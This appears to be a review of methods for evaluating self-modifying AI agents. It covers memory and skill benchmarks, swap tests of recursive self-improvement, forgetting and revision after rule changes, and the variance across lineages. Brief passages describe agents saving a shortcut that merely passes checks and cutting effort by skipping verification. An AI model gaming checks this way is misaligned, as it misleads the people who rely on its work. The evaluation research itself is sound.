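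In the invoice example, the assistant spent effort reviewing the first batch and writing its rule. The unchanged copy could spend the same amount of effort double-checking the second batch. If the copy also files seventeen correctly, the rule gave no advantage on that batch. It might still give one over a year, because the assistant writes the rule once, while the copy would have to double-check every batch.

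### Reset, Frozen and Evolving

EvoLink-Bench runs each stream of tasks under three conditions:

- **Reset.** The tester restores the workspace and the assistant's stored state before each task. The assistant makes no deliberate updates between tasks.
- **Frozen.** The workspace and stored state carry over, but the update step that normally follows a task is off.
- **Evolving.** Everything carries over, and the update step runs if the harness has one.

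Writing M for the average score in a condition, Chen and colleagues report two contrasts:

Δ(persist) = M(Frozen) − M(Reset)

Δ(E−F) = M(Evolving) − M(Frozen)

Δ(persist) measures the difference associated with keeping material from earlier work. In the Frozen condition, for example, the invoice assistant can still use the supplier folders from the first batch. Δ(E−F) measures the further difference associated with deliberate updates, such as adding the rule to AGENTS.md.

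The formulas don't cleanly separate the two. Reset restores the workspace as well as the memory, so Δ(persist) includes the benefit of both old notes and half-finished work. An assistant in the Frozen condition can also still write ordinary files. If it leaves a list of filing tips beside the invoices, it may learn from them later even though its update step is off. OpenClaw keeps its memory files in the workspace, so a tester would have to make them read-only to get a true Frozen condition.

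### EvoLink-Bench: five harnesses under three conditions

The benchmark has two levels, knowledge tasks and capability tasks. The knowledge tasks extend the ClawArena histories. The owner explains a rule once, such as how to grade evidence, and later asks the assistant to apply it without explaining it again. The owner may also correct the rule or make an exception for a single request. In the threads that end with a test of recall, a median of 19 other tasks come between the explanation and the test. The capability tasks cover programming, data analysis, customer service and training small models. An assistant practises a capability on several tasks and then faces a new task.

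Later tasks can depend on earlier results. In one stream, for example, the assistant prepares a data table and must later use it to predict house prices.

Chen and colleagues tested three models, each in five harnesses. Hermes, Prime Agent, Adaptive Auto-Harness and OpenCode ran with every model. The fifth harness was DeepSeek Harness for DeepSeek V4 Flash, ZCode for GLM-5.3 and Codex for GPT-6.1 Terra. The tests produced 19,635 scored task slots, where a slot is one position in a stream under one harness and one condition. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 did fewer tasks than GPT-6.1 Terra, without the streams dedicated to dependencies between files, so scores are comparable only within a model.

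These are the average scores out of 100 for DeepSeek V4 Flash on 181 knowledge tasks:

| Harness | Reset | Frozen | Evolving | Frozen − Reset | Evolving − Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 66.08 | 68.40 | 74.75 | +2.32 | +6.35 |
| Prime Agent | 61.71 | 70.83 | 64.09 | +9.12 | −6.74 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 71.49 | 76.57 | 92.15 | +5.08 | +15.58 |
| OpenCode | 81.38 | 86.80 | 89.12 | +5.41 | +2.32 |
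| DeepSeek Harness | 76.91 | 84.48 | 89.45 | +7.57 | +4.97 |

At first sight, Hermes gained 2.32 points from keeping its state (68.40 − 66.08) and another 6.35 from updating it (74.75 − 68.40). Prime Agent seems to have gained 9.12 points from keeping its state and then lost 6.74 of them by updating it.

But Hermes didn't update anything. Chen and colleagues compared snapshots of each harness's memory, skills and other learned material before and after tasks, and none shows a saved change for Hermes. It has an update step, but several of its attempts failed and the system undid them. OpenCode and DeepSeek Harness had no update step in these tests. Frozen and Evolving were effectively the same condition for all three harnesses, yet all three scored higher under Evolving on both levels, by 2.32 to 13.85 points.

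This accidental control makes the other results hard to interpret. On the capability tasks, Prime Agent scored 14.77 points higher in Evolving than in Frozen. It did rewrite its stored state, but the gain is less impressive because Hermes gained 13.85 points without saving any changes. All six of these differences favour Evolving, so something other than random variation may have raised the scores, such as a change in the test software between runs. With GLM-5.3, the differences for harnesses that saved nothing ranged from −3.90 to +5.95, with no consistent direction.

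Adaptive Auto-Harness gained 15.58 points on the knowledge tasks, well above what the harnesses without updates gained there, so this is the best candidate for a real effect with this model. Its gain shrank to 1.33 points with GLM-5.3, and it lost 3.04 points with GPT-6.1 Terra. Prime Agent lost 7.90 points with GLM-5.3 but gained 22.95 with GPT-6.1 Terra, where it did better in 19 of 20 streams. A few lucky tasks are unlikely to explain a gain across so many streams, but a difference between the two sets of runs could, and the audit of saved changes did not cover GPT-6.1 Terra.

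Chen and colleagues decline to read either contrast as a causal effect. They give several reasons:

- Unequal budgets. They could not confirm that every run had the same allowance of model calls and tool calls.
- Replaced runs. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, they kept 211 of the 300 original stream runs and replaced 89, and the runs used several versions of the test software. They did choose which runs to replace before seeing the new scores.
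- No repeats. Without repeated runs, they cannot estimate how much a score would vary by chance.
- No learner. Some harnesses had no update step for the Evolving condition to switch on.

They also did not remove individual saved lessons to see whether the later score fell. They recommend doing this, or keeping the lesson but blocking the assistant from retrieving it. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) runs a similar test by switching off access to stored material, and also runs a second agent through the same tasks without any updates.

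The contrast between Frozen and Reset is more consistent. Assistants that kept their state scored higher on the knowledge tasks in all 15 combinations of model and harness, but on the capability tasks in only nine. The design nearly guarantees the first result, because an assistant that has lost a rule can't apply it when the owner doesn't repeat it. The result confirms that the harnesses can retain information. The capability tasks are a harder test of whether earlier work makes an assistant more skilful, and the benefit there was often close to zero.

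### Continual AutoResearch: a head start that fades

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) made a simpler comparison under more uniform conditions. Their agents do machine-learning research. In each task, the agent gets data and 30 minutes either to write and improve a program that makes predictions or to find an equation that fits the data. It can submit many solutions and chooses one as final, but it never sees its score on the hidden test.

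A persistent agent works through three to five related tasks in one session, keeping its conversation, files and results. A reset agent starts each task in a new session with an empty workspace. Both have the same model, tasks and time limit. There is no Frozen condition between these two, so the comparison can show whether keeping everything helps, but not whether any benefit comes from a lesson, a reusable program or the conversation.

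Qin and colleagues measured the final score and also how quickly the agent found good solutions. The second measure is

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ r(t) dt

where B is the time limit and r(t) is the hidden-test score of the best solution submitted by time t, or zero before the first valid one. An agent that finds a good solution after five minutes gets a higher U than one that finds the same solution after 25. The table gives persistent minus reset, in points on a 100-point scale, averaged over 32 tasks:

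| Agent | Final score | Search measure U | U with equal numbers of solutions | Minutes to first valid solution (persistent / reset) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +0.4 | +21.3 | +1.7 | 9.5 / 18.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7.6 | +20.9 | +6.5 | 7.7 / 16.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.9 | +7.5 | −0.5 | 7.7 / 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | −0.8 | +6.1 | +0.1 | 6.1 / 8.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.2 | +3.0 | +1.2 | 8.4 / 9.2 |

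All five persistent agents searched more efficiently than the reset agents, but the reset agents gradually caught up. The best solution from the persistent agents was ahead by an average of 24.0 points a quarter of the way through the time limit, 15.7 at the halfway mark, 6.5 at three quarters and 1.2 at the deadline. If the runs had stopped after seven or eight minutes, the study would have reported a large benefit.

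The head start comes mostly from reaching a first valid solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions from each run, only Sonnet kept a large advantage. When they measured only the improvement after the first valid solution, every persistent agent did worse than its reset counterpart. Part of what the agents carried over may have been how to submit their work, which is useful but different from becoming a better researcher. Sonnet made 71 failed submissions when reset and 15 when persistent, and Kimi made 14 when reset and two when persistent.

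Also, Sonnet's 7.6-point gain in final score came mostly from two of the nine task families, equation-finding and energy forecasting, which gained 41.2 and 18.5 points. The other seven gained about 1.2 points on average.

In a smaller experiment on the energy-forecasting tasks, Qin and colleagues started each task in a new session and carried information over only through "insight cards", short summaries the agents had written about earlier experiments. Some agents received cards from earlier tasks in the same series, some received cards from an unrelated series, and some received none. The unrelated cards, like unrelated practice in MC-EvoBench, test whether the content matters. Relevant cards gave Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol better first solutions than unrelated cards did, by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but made their search less efficient overall. Sonnet showed the opposite pattern. For Sonnet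 and GPT-5.4, relevant and unrelated cards improved the final score by similar amounts compared with no cards. Without the unrelated cards as a comparison, that gain would have appeared to come from the lessons on the relevant ones.

Most of these results come from a single pair of runs. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison three times for GPT-5.6-Sol and found that its gain in U varied by up to 7.14 points. They consider this variation small, and it is small compared with the gains of about 21 points for Kimi and Sonnet, but it is about as large as the other three agents' gains, or larger. There is better evidence that the lead faded than there is for any one agent's average, since all five agents were ahead at the halfway mark and only Kimi and Sonnet were still ahead at the end.

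### A better assistant or a better improver?

Self-modification can improve how accurately the assistant files invoices, or it can improve the improver, the procedure that proposes and applies changes. For example, if the assistant starts recording the reason for each correction when it reviews its mistakes, it may write better rules from then on without filing today's invoices any better. "Recursive self-improvement" usually refers to this second kind of progress, in which each improvement helps produce the next.

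A rising score can't show that the improver has become better. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, two versions of a system, A and B, both score zero, but any improver can raise A by 0.1 and B by 0.8 because B is easier to fix. If the early improver works on A and the later one works on B, the later one appears far better even though the improvers are identical. An excellent improver may also look poor if the assistant it works on already files nineteen invoices out of twenty, because there is little left to gain.

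Let g(s, I) be the expected gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. A run of self-modification measures g(s₁, I₁), then g(s₂, I₂), and so on, with a new system and a new improver each time. Whether the improver got better depends on g(s, I₂) − g(s, I₁), which holds the system fixed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if the state of the system completely determines its improver, no number of ordinary runs is enough to determine this difference.

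They call the remedy a swap test. For the invoice assistant, it might go like this:

1. Save the assistant's procedure for reviewing mistakes in January and again in June.
2. Make two identical copies of one assistant. Equal scores are not enough, because A and B had equal scores as well.
3. Give one copy the January procedure and the other the June procedure.
4. Let both practise on the same invoices with the same budget, changing themselves as they go.
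5. Score the two resulting assistants on new invoices.

If the copy with the June procedure ends up better by more than chance would explain, the self-modification procedure has improved, at least for that starting assistant.

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a model. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code and keeps the new version if it scores higher on hidden data. Every version gets the same budget for each task. In eight days, the outer loop tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

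The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence by itself, because noisy scores can make useless changes look like improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a loop that tries 99 useless changes and accepts each one that sets a new record will accept 4.2 on average. Their calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes independent errors. Still, AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in one run, which is not far above 4.2, and two and four in two further runs. Tests on other tasks are more convincing. On four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites, the final agent matched or beat an agent that engineers had developed over two years.

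That is good evidence of a better research agent, but it doesn't show whether the new agents were also better at improving agents, because the engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run. To find out, Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test. They used the version accepted at step 47 as the starting system in two sets of three runs, each 50 steps long. That same version did the rewriting in one set, and the engineers' agent did it in the other.

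The average final scores were 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The step-47 agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, which might mean that it improves systems faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because scores vary too much across the three runs for each agent. Settling the question would require more runs and then outside tests of every final agent, which they consider prohibitively expensive. The test does show that the step-47 agent is not obviously worse at improving systems.

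At least one swap test has favoured the later improver. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can change its training data, harness and model, and can also revise how it chooses those changes. Chen, Zhu and Zheng report that the team gave two copies of the system the same budget, and that the copy with the original improver gained 4.9 points while the copy with the updated improver gained 7.2. The experiments covered programming and science questions with fixed answers, where a program can check every result, which gives a much clearer signal to learn from than an owner's correction.

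The result of a swap test can also depend on the model. In an earlier system called STOP, the later improver beat the original when it ran on GPT-4, but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

### What 90 studies tested

Chen, Zhu and Zheng also counted how often researchers run the tests that their claims require. They searched for papers on recursive self-improvement posted by October 17, 2026 and found 173. Of these, 114 described and tested a working system, and 90 called that system recursively self-improving. They distinguish five claims that such a paper might make:

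| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs | How many studies reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The final system is better than the first | A comparison on tasks that nobody used to choose changes | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Accumulation | Performance rises over successive rounds | Independent tests of versions along the way | 27 of the 45 that make the claim (60%) |
| Repeatability | The whole process works when run again | Two or more complete reruns, each independently tested | 20 of 90 (22%) |
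| Improver gain | The later improver makes better changes | A swap test with equal budgets | 4 of the 26 that make the claim (15%) |
| Compounding | The improver's gains themselves keep growing | A series of swap tests | Not counted |

The claims aren't successive stages. A process can reliably produce a better final system without improving at every round, and a fixed improver can satisfy the first three claims. A developer who only wants an assistant that files invoices well may need only the first. Even for that claim, a study that credits the self-modification should compare it with other uses of the same amount of computing. Of the 90 studies, 87% had some kind of baseline, but only 33 (37%) had a comparison with a matched budget.

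The shortage of swap tests is mainly a problem of study design. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, and the new process came out ahead in 22 of them. Four ran a swap test with equal budgets. Another three started both improvers from the same system but did not say whether the budgets were equal. Seven compared a complete run in which the improver could change with one in which it stayed fixed. Despite the similar name, the fixed-improver run differs from EvoLink-Bench's Frozen condition because its system still updates itself. Such a comparison can show that letting the improver change helped over the whole run, but it can't show that the later improver would beat the earlier one from the same start, because the two systems soon differ. The other nine compared something else, such as two different methods.

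Whether a study includes reruns depends mostly on money, since each one repeats the entire self-modification process. Of the 90 studies, 66 reported a single run or did not give the number, so readers can't tell whether their results were typical or unusually lucky.

The percentages are approximate. A language model did the first round of classification, and a person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. A third reader reviewed their 177 disagreements and sided with the person in 174. Among the 22 studies in the checked sample that called their systems recursively self-improving, 45% tested on tasks that had not been used for selection and 14% tested two or more reruns. The true figure for the product claim may therefore be well below 60%. The count of four out of 26 is more reliable because a separate reader checked every comparison of improvers.

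A missing test doesn't mean that a system failed to improve. The census also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Most of the 90 studies worked in fields such as programming and mathematics, where checking an answer takes little effort. Someone testing a personal assistant has to build the mailbox, the owner and the verifier before running a single comparison, so reruns and swap tests will be harder to do.

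## Do changes last, carry over and get revised?

Testing the invoice assistant only at the end of the year can show whether its changes helped overall, but not whether it filed best in April and has been getting worse since, or whether it improved at invoices while forgetting how the owner likes meetings arranged.

*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that modify themselves while practising command-line jobs and expert exam questions. One method, AHE, lets an agent rewrite its own harness. The original agent solved 34 of 80 practice tasks and the final one solved 43. After the fourth of five rounds, however, the agent solved only six because it had broken the code that assembles messages for the model. The last round repaired that code. The final agent failed four tasks that the original had solved, although some of that could be chance.

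A second AHE run, which practised only on exam questions, never recovered. Its score on questions from fields it had not practised rose from 21.2% to 25.0% by the third round but was zero at the end, so a tester who checked only at the third round would have seen an improvement.

### Testing at checkpoints

Checkpoint testing means examining the assistant after every update:

1. Save a snapshot of the persistent state.
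2. Make a read-only copy, so that the assistant can consult its notes and skills but not change them.
3. Run the copy on held-out tasks, using the same ones at every checkpoint.
4. Delete the copy and let the original continue from where it stopped.

The original never sees the held-out tasks or their scores, because if it took the same test after each update and kept notes, the test would become practice. Testers can also skew the results. If they choose the version with the best checkpoint score, that score overstates how well the version performs. Zheng and colleagues choose a version on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

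### EvoPathBench: streams and measures

*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (September 2026) builds a benchmark, EvoPathBench, around this method. Its agents are traders rather than office assistants, working in a simulated market based on records from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. They may change their stored notes or skills but not their model or tools. In each episode, an agent has three chances to place orders over 24 market steps. Its score is its return on starting wealth, minus penalties for breaking trading limits or letting losses grow too large.

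The release contains 1,800 streams across six kinds of market, such as one where trends persist and one where prices drift back to an underlying value. Each stream has five learning episodes with an opportunity to update after each, so testing before the first and after every one gives six checkpoints, K₀ to K₅. There are 600 streams of each of these types:

- **Accumulation.** All five episodes come from one kind of market. The tester checks whether the agent can apply what it learned to new episodes.
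- **Interference.** Two episodes from one kind of market are followed by three from other kinds. The tester checks whether the first skill survives.
- **Reversal.** After three episodes, the relation that the agent has been learning turns into its opposite for the last two. The agent has to work this out from its results.

Let Yₖ be the agent's score on a held-out episode at checkpoint k, and Bₖ the score of a baseline agent that goes through the same stream without storing anything. E is the average over episodes and repeats.

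| Measure | Definition | What it would miss if used alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | E[Yₖ − Bₖ] | Whether the stored notes and skills produced the gain, and whether it will last |
| State effect | E[Yₖ − Yₖ(off)], where "off" means the agent can't use its stored material during the test | Which note or skill mattered |
| Retention loss, L | max(0, Y₂ − Y₅) | Whether the agent had learned anything worth keeping |
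| Worst losses | The mean of the largest 10% or 20% of values of L | How the agent does in a typical stream |
| Revision gain | E[(Y₄ − Y₃) − (B₄ − B₃)] after one update; the same with Y₅ and B₅ after two | Whether the agent ends up good, since a bad start leaves more room to improve |

The state-off test goes further than the Frozen condition, which leaves the notes readable.

For both loss measures, the study subtracts the baseline's figure. The baseline has nothing to forget, yet its score fell between K₂ and K₅ in 23.6% of cases, presumably through random variation. Without the subtraction, such drops would count as forgetting.

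### Gains that don't carry over

The study compared the baseline with nine other methods, using two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3. It tested the final version of each agent on similar episodes, with new prices and settings, and on shifted episodes, which also changed how the agent saw the market or whom it traded against. For the invoice assistant, a similar test would be new invoices from the usual suppliers, and a shifted one might present them in unfamiliar accounting software. These are some of the results, apparently in percentage points of return:

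| Method | Gain, similar episodes | Gain, shifted episodes | State effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.597 | +0.537 | +1.238 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.822 | +0.293 | +0.450 |
| SkillOpt | +0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 |
| SkillGrad | +0.555 | −0.383 | +0.005 |
| SkillX | +0.252 | −0.091 | +0.089 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 |

The first five methods write skills, and all five did worse on the shifted episodes. SkillBoost lost about two thirds of its gain. SkillOpt went from 0.763 above the baseline to 0.273 below it. Both SkillOpt figures come from the same final checkpoint, so the drop means the skill failed to carry over to new conditions, not that it decayed over time.

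Switching off SkillBoost's skill file lowered its score by 1.238, which is good evidence that the file was responsible for the gain. SkillOpt's result is harder to interpret. An agent without its skill file should behave like the baseline, so the state effect should be close to the average of SkillOpt's two gains, or about 0.25 if both kinds of episode count equally. The reported effect is −0.032. If chance can produce a gap of that size, it could also produce SkillOpt's loss on shifted episodes. Chance is less likely to explain SkillBoost's lead, which is much larger, but an independent test would be valuable because the team that built the benchmark also developed SkillBoost.

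Even with a positive average, SkillBoost had failures. It ran one saved version 50 times on each of two episodes. That version beat the baseline in 43 runs on the similar episode and fell below it in 48 runs on the shifted one.

An owner who switches language models also needs the assistant's changes to carry over. Skills that SkillBoost wrote with Qwen3.8-Max raised the smaller Qwen3.8-27B's score by 1.96, but raised Qwen3.5-9B's by only 0.03. In the SEAGym experiments, a harness that evolved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised GLM's success rate by 7.3 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. Those differences are about four and two tasks out of 55, so they are weak evidence about either model. Repeating the held-out tests after changing the model would still be sensible.

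Agents outside trading have similar trouble. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested agents on simulated household chores, customer service, online shopping and web navigation. The agents practised on tasks that their model had already failed three times. They updated their memory, skills or harness only after failures, without seeing scores or correct answers. After an update, they solved some of the failed tasks when they retried them, but their scores on held-out tasks barely rose and sometimes fell. Extending the household practice to 800 tasks didn't help.

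Part of the trouble was bad diagnosis. In customer service, for example, 53% of the memory updates that the researchers inspected for Qwen3.5-27B gave the wrong cause. Even when Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had checked and found correct, the agents recovered more of the old failures, but in four of five set-ups they did no better on held-out tasks than agents with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons were tied to the details of the original task. For example, knowing that a supplier's March invoice was in the spam folder may not help much with the April invoice.

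Agents that learned from successes improved more on held-out tasks. However, they practised on different tasks from the other agents, ones their model could already solve reliably, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of a successful example. The result still suggests that an assistant should record what worked as well as what went wrong.

### Forgetting is uneven

In EvoPathBench's Interference streams, the average conceals a few severe losses:

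| Method | Cases in which the score fell | Average fall in those cases | Mean of the worst 10% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.6% | 3.113 | 7.461 |
| SkillOpt | 20.8% | 5.631 | 12.666 |
| SkillBoost | 21.3% | 3.414 | 5.799 |

SkillOpt's score fell slightly less often than the baseline's, but its falls were much larger. Counting only how often an agent forgets would therefore make SkillOpt look safe. SkillBoost's score fell in about a fifth of cases but rose by 0.863 on average between the two checkpoints.

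A low retention loss can be misleading. SkillX had smaller losses than the baseline but had gained little in the first place. A method can also reduce measured losses just by making an agent trade more cautiously, so that its results vary less. A tester should read retention loss together with the gain at K₂, measured before the unrelated learning begins.

How an assistant stores a lesson affects what the lesson can interfere with. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes experiments in which edits to shared prompts or workspaces disrupted earlier or unseen tasks. Retrieving only the relevant lessons confined the changes, but caused conflicts when similar requests needed different procedures. For example, a search program may rate an invoice and a credit note as nearly identical even though they belong in different folders.

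The order of learning episodes also matters. EvoPathBench gave agents the same five episodes in three orders. SkillOpt had a larger final gain than SkillBoost in the original order (+5.615 versus −0.205), but a smaller one in reverse (−3.852 versus +5.887). This was a small test, but AgentStream's scores also varied widely with task order, so results from a single task order are a poor basis for choosing between methods.

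### SEA-Eval: memorising or learning?

*SEA-Eval* uses three sequences of web and computer tasks to distinguish learning a method from memorising the steps:

- **Correlated.** The assistant does the same task three times and then two variants, which might change the search term or the file name but need the same method.
- **Orth-Same.** It does a task once, then three unrelated tasks, then the original again.
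- **Orth-Similar.** This is the same, except that the last task is a variant of the first.

If the improvement disappears when the variants begin, the assistant was probably memorising. If it lasts through the variants but not the unrelated tasks, the assistant learned something that is easily disturbed.

The benchmark measures effort as well as success. Effort here means the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. When an assistant already completes nearly every task, its success rate can't rise much, but it may still learn to do the work with fewer tokens. The published results cover only the easy tasks. In the Correlated sequence, the assistants used these average numbers of tokens, in thousands:

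| Assistant | First run | Second run | Third run | First variant | Second variant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 79 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,059 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 94 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 116 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes | 356 | 271 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, but by the third run OpenClaw used nearly 18 times as many tokens. The success rates are not fully comparable across all five systems, because Claude Code, Codex and Hermes had a 15-minute time limit, while GenericAgent and OpenClaw did not. Codex also ran on GPT-5.5, while the rest used Claude Opus 4.6.

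OpenClaw's average effort fell by 41% between the first and third runs, and it was lower still on the variants. The median change was close to zero, so a few high-effort tasks probably account for most of the fall. OpenClaw seems to have learned to do some tasks with much less effort, while most took as much as before. The study concludes that effort barely fell with repetition and calls this "pseudo-evolution", which is too harsh, at least on these figures.

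The unrelated tasks give clearer evidence against OpenClaw. After them, its median token use was 13.1% lower than before them on the same task but 22.2% higher on a variant, as one would expect if it had memorised steps. GenericAgent's was lower on both, by 35.2% and 29.2%. However, the assistants had practised the task only once before the interruption, but three times in the Correlated sequence, so the difference between the sequences isn't due to interruption alone. The test also didn't include an assistant with an empty memory, so the variants may simply have needed more work.

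*SEA-Eval* also ranks the assistants by a composite score, which puts GenericAgent first. Two of the score's components are supposed to measure stability after interference, but the published values compare consecutive runs in the Correlated sequence, with no unrelated tasks in between. GenericAgent also comes from the same research group as *SEA-Eval*, which is another reason to rely on the individual results rather than the ranking.

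A fall in token use counts as learning only if the work remains as good. An assistant will also use fewer tokens if it stops checking the amounts on invoices or gives up early.

### When the rule changes

Keeping an old lesson is a fault if the lesson has stopped being true. In EvoPathBench's Reversal streams, the tester scores the agent on an episode under the new relation at K₃, before it has met any examples, and again after each of two updates. These are the gains over the baseline:

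| Method | K₃ | K₄ | K₅ | Revision gain after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.628 | −0.157 | +0.088 | +0.716 |
| SkillOpt | +0.025 | −0.559 | +0.439 | +0.414 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.189 | −0.445 | +0.414 | +0.225 |
| SkillBoost | −0.283 | +0.383 | +0.001 | +0.284 |

Single-Evidence Memory had the largest revision gain, but mostly because it started so badly, and it finished barely above the baseline. SkillOpt and Trace2Skill got worse before they improved, while SkillBoost adapted after one update and then lost the benefit. None of the revision gains remained statistically significant after a Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers test many results at once. The study therefore doesn't show that any method adapts reliably, although two examples of the new relation may be too few to learn from.

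An agent's test for accepting changes can make it reject a lesson it needs. SkillBoost writes several candidate skill files, tries them on past tasks, and saves one only if the average score improves and fewer than 25% of the tasks get worse. In one case, after a reversal, it rejected a candidate that raised the score on the new task by 12.141 but lowered the average on earlier tasks by 2.936. The published averages imply three earlier tasks and one new one, so a single worse result was 25% of the tasks and enough to reject the candidate.

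Those earlier tasks followed the old relation, so they penalised the change the agent needed to make. The same would happen if the owner decided to file invoices by project and the assistant checked its new rule against last year's supplier folders. Dropping the veto wouldn't have solved the problem, because the candidate with the best overall average did well on the old tasks but lost 8.924 on the new one.

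More generally, the team found that such safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards made the agent more cautious but no better at telling good updates from bad ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) proposes refining an update as a third option besides accepting or rejecting it. For example, the invoice assistant could limit its new rule to invoices dated after the change and keep the old rule for the archive.

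Personal assistants have an advantage over traders because their owners can tell them when a rule has changed. When Xue and colleagues stated corrections outright, assistants in the Hermes harness scored 0.12 to 0.36 higher on a 0-to-1 scale with their saved material than without it. They still made mistakes, often because the correction stayed in the record of one conversation and the assistant read an older note in the next session. Making Hermes overwrite the old note at the end of each session raised the gain with one model from 0.12 to 0.16. Adding four other changes raised it to 0.24, though results varied more between runs.

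An assistant that overwrites a rule may not be able to tell its owner later what the old rule was. *EvoArena* (2026) describes a memory system that uses the latest version by default but keeps a history of changes it can consult. This improved accuracy on sequences of related tasks by 3.7%.

Many changes reach an assistant only indirectly. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which new information makes an old memory invalid. Models often accepted requests that assumed the old facts were still true, and they had difficulty recognising that one change can invalidate related memories. For instance, if a supplier moves abroad, the assistant may update the address but keep applying the old tax rule. A test of revision should therefore include invoices affected by the move and a request from an owner who has forgotten about it.

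## How many repeated trials are enough?

Suppose the tester saves the invoice assistant just after it has written its filing rule, then has ten copies file the second batch. The ten scores show how much performance varies when the rule stays the same, but not whether the assistant would write an equally good rule if it had to learn again. A copy that started over might misread the owner's correction and sort by arrival date within each supplier's folder, and another might write nothing down. To find out, the tester has to start new lineages from the snapshot taken before the first batch.

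What to repeat depends on the claim. An owner deciding whether to keep a particular version of an assistant needs repeated tests of that version, while a researcher claiming that a self-modification method works needs repeated lineages.

### Why a long task stream is still one result

Tasks in a stream aren't independent, because a lesson from an early task can affect all the later ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a case from a set of 109 web tasks about maps in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*. When the map website failed to show a route, an agent estimated the driving distance from the straight-line distance. The estimate was sometimes good enough to pass, so the agent saved the trick and used it again. Chance partly determined whether this happened, and the earlier the trick entered the agent's memory, the more often the agent retrieved it. A run in which the agent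 saves the trick early therefore doesn't provide 109 separate pieces of evidence.

If each lineage has m outcomes with correlation ρ between them, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the outcomes were independent. With 20 invoices per lineage and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is 4.8, so 100 invoices from five lineages carry about as much information as 21 independent ones.

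Ye and colleagues tested two ways of keeping memory with the model GPT-5-mini: ReasoningBank, which AgentStream also used, and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves reusable steps from successful tasks. They ran each method three times from an empty memory in each of three task orders. On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the average success rates were:

| Method | No memory | Default order | First shuffled order | Second shuffled order |
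|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |

The default order starts with easier tasks, which may let an agent collect sound lessons before it needs them. A real owner's requests are unlikely to arrive in that order. Order mattered much less for ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, where tasks also involve images. It scored between 55.6% and 56.4% in all three orders, compared with 54.9% without memory.

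Results also varied a lot between runs that used the same order. The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that self-improvement amplifies noise. That conclusion is shaky because three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the pattern weakened with other models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in eight of 12 comparisons with GPT-5-mini, seven of 12 with GPT-OSS-120B and five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence is stronger that the variation can be large. In a test of office software, one agent's best and worst runs on the file-storage tasks differed by 14.1 percentage points when it could rewrite its own prompt and skills, and by 4.7 when it could not.

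Three more runs of ReasoningBank in the default order changed its gain only slightly, from 1.5 points to 1.4. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if memory had no effect, fell from 0.23 to 0.07. Six lineages were still too few to distinguish the gain from chance at the usual 0.05 threshold.

### Two sources of variation

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, separate the luck involved in testing an assistant from the luck involved in producing it. Let A be the version that a lineage ends with, Ŷ its score on one test, and Y(A) its average score over endless repeated tests. Let μ be the average of Y(A) over all the lineages that the method might produce. Then

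Ŷ − μ = (Ŷ − Y(A)) + (Y(A) − μ)

The first bracket is luck in the test, and the second is luck in the lineage. Now square both sides and take the average. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because for any given version the luck in the test averages to zero. What remains is

Var(Ŷ) = σ² + τ²

where σ² is the evaluation noise, or how much repeated tests of one version differ, and τ² is how much the true quality of the final versions differs from lineage to lineage.

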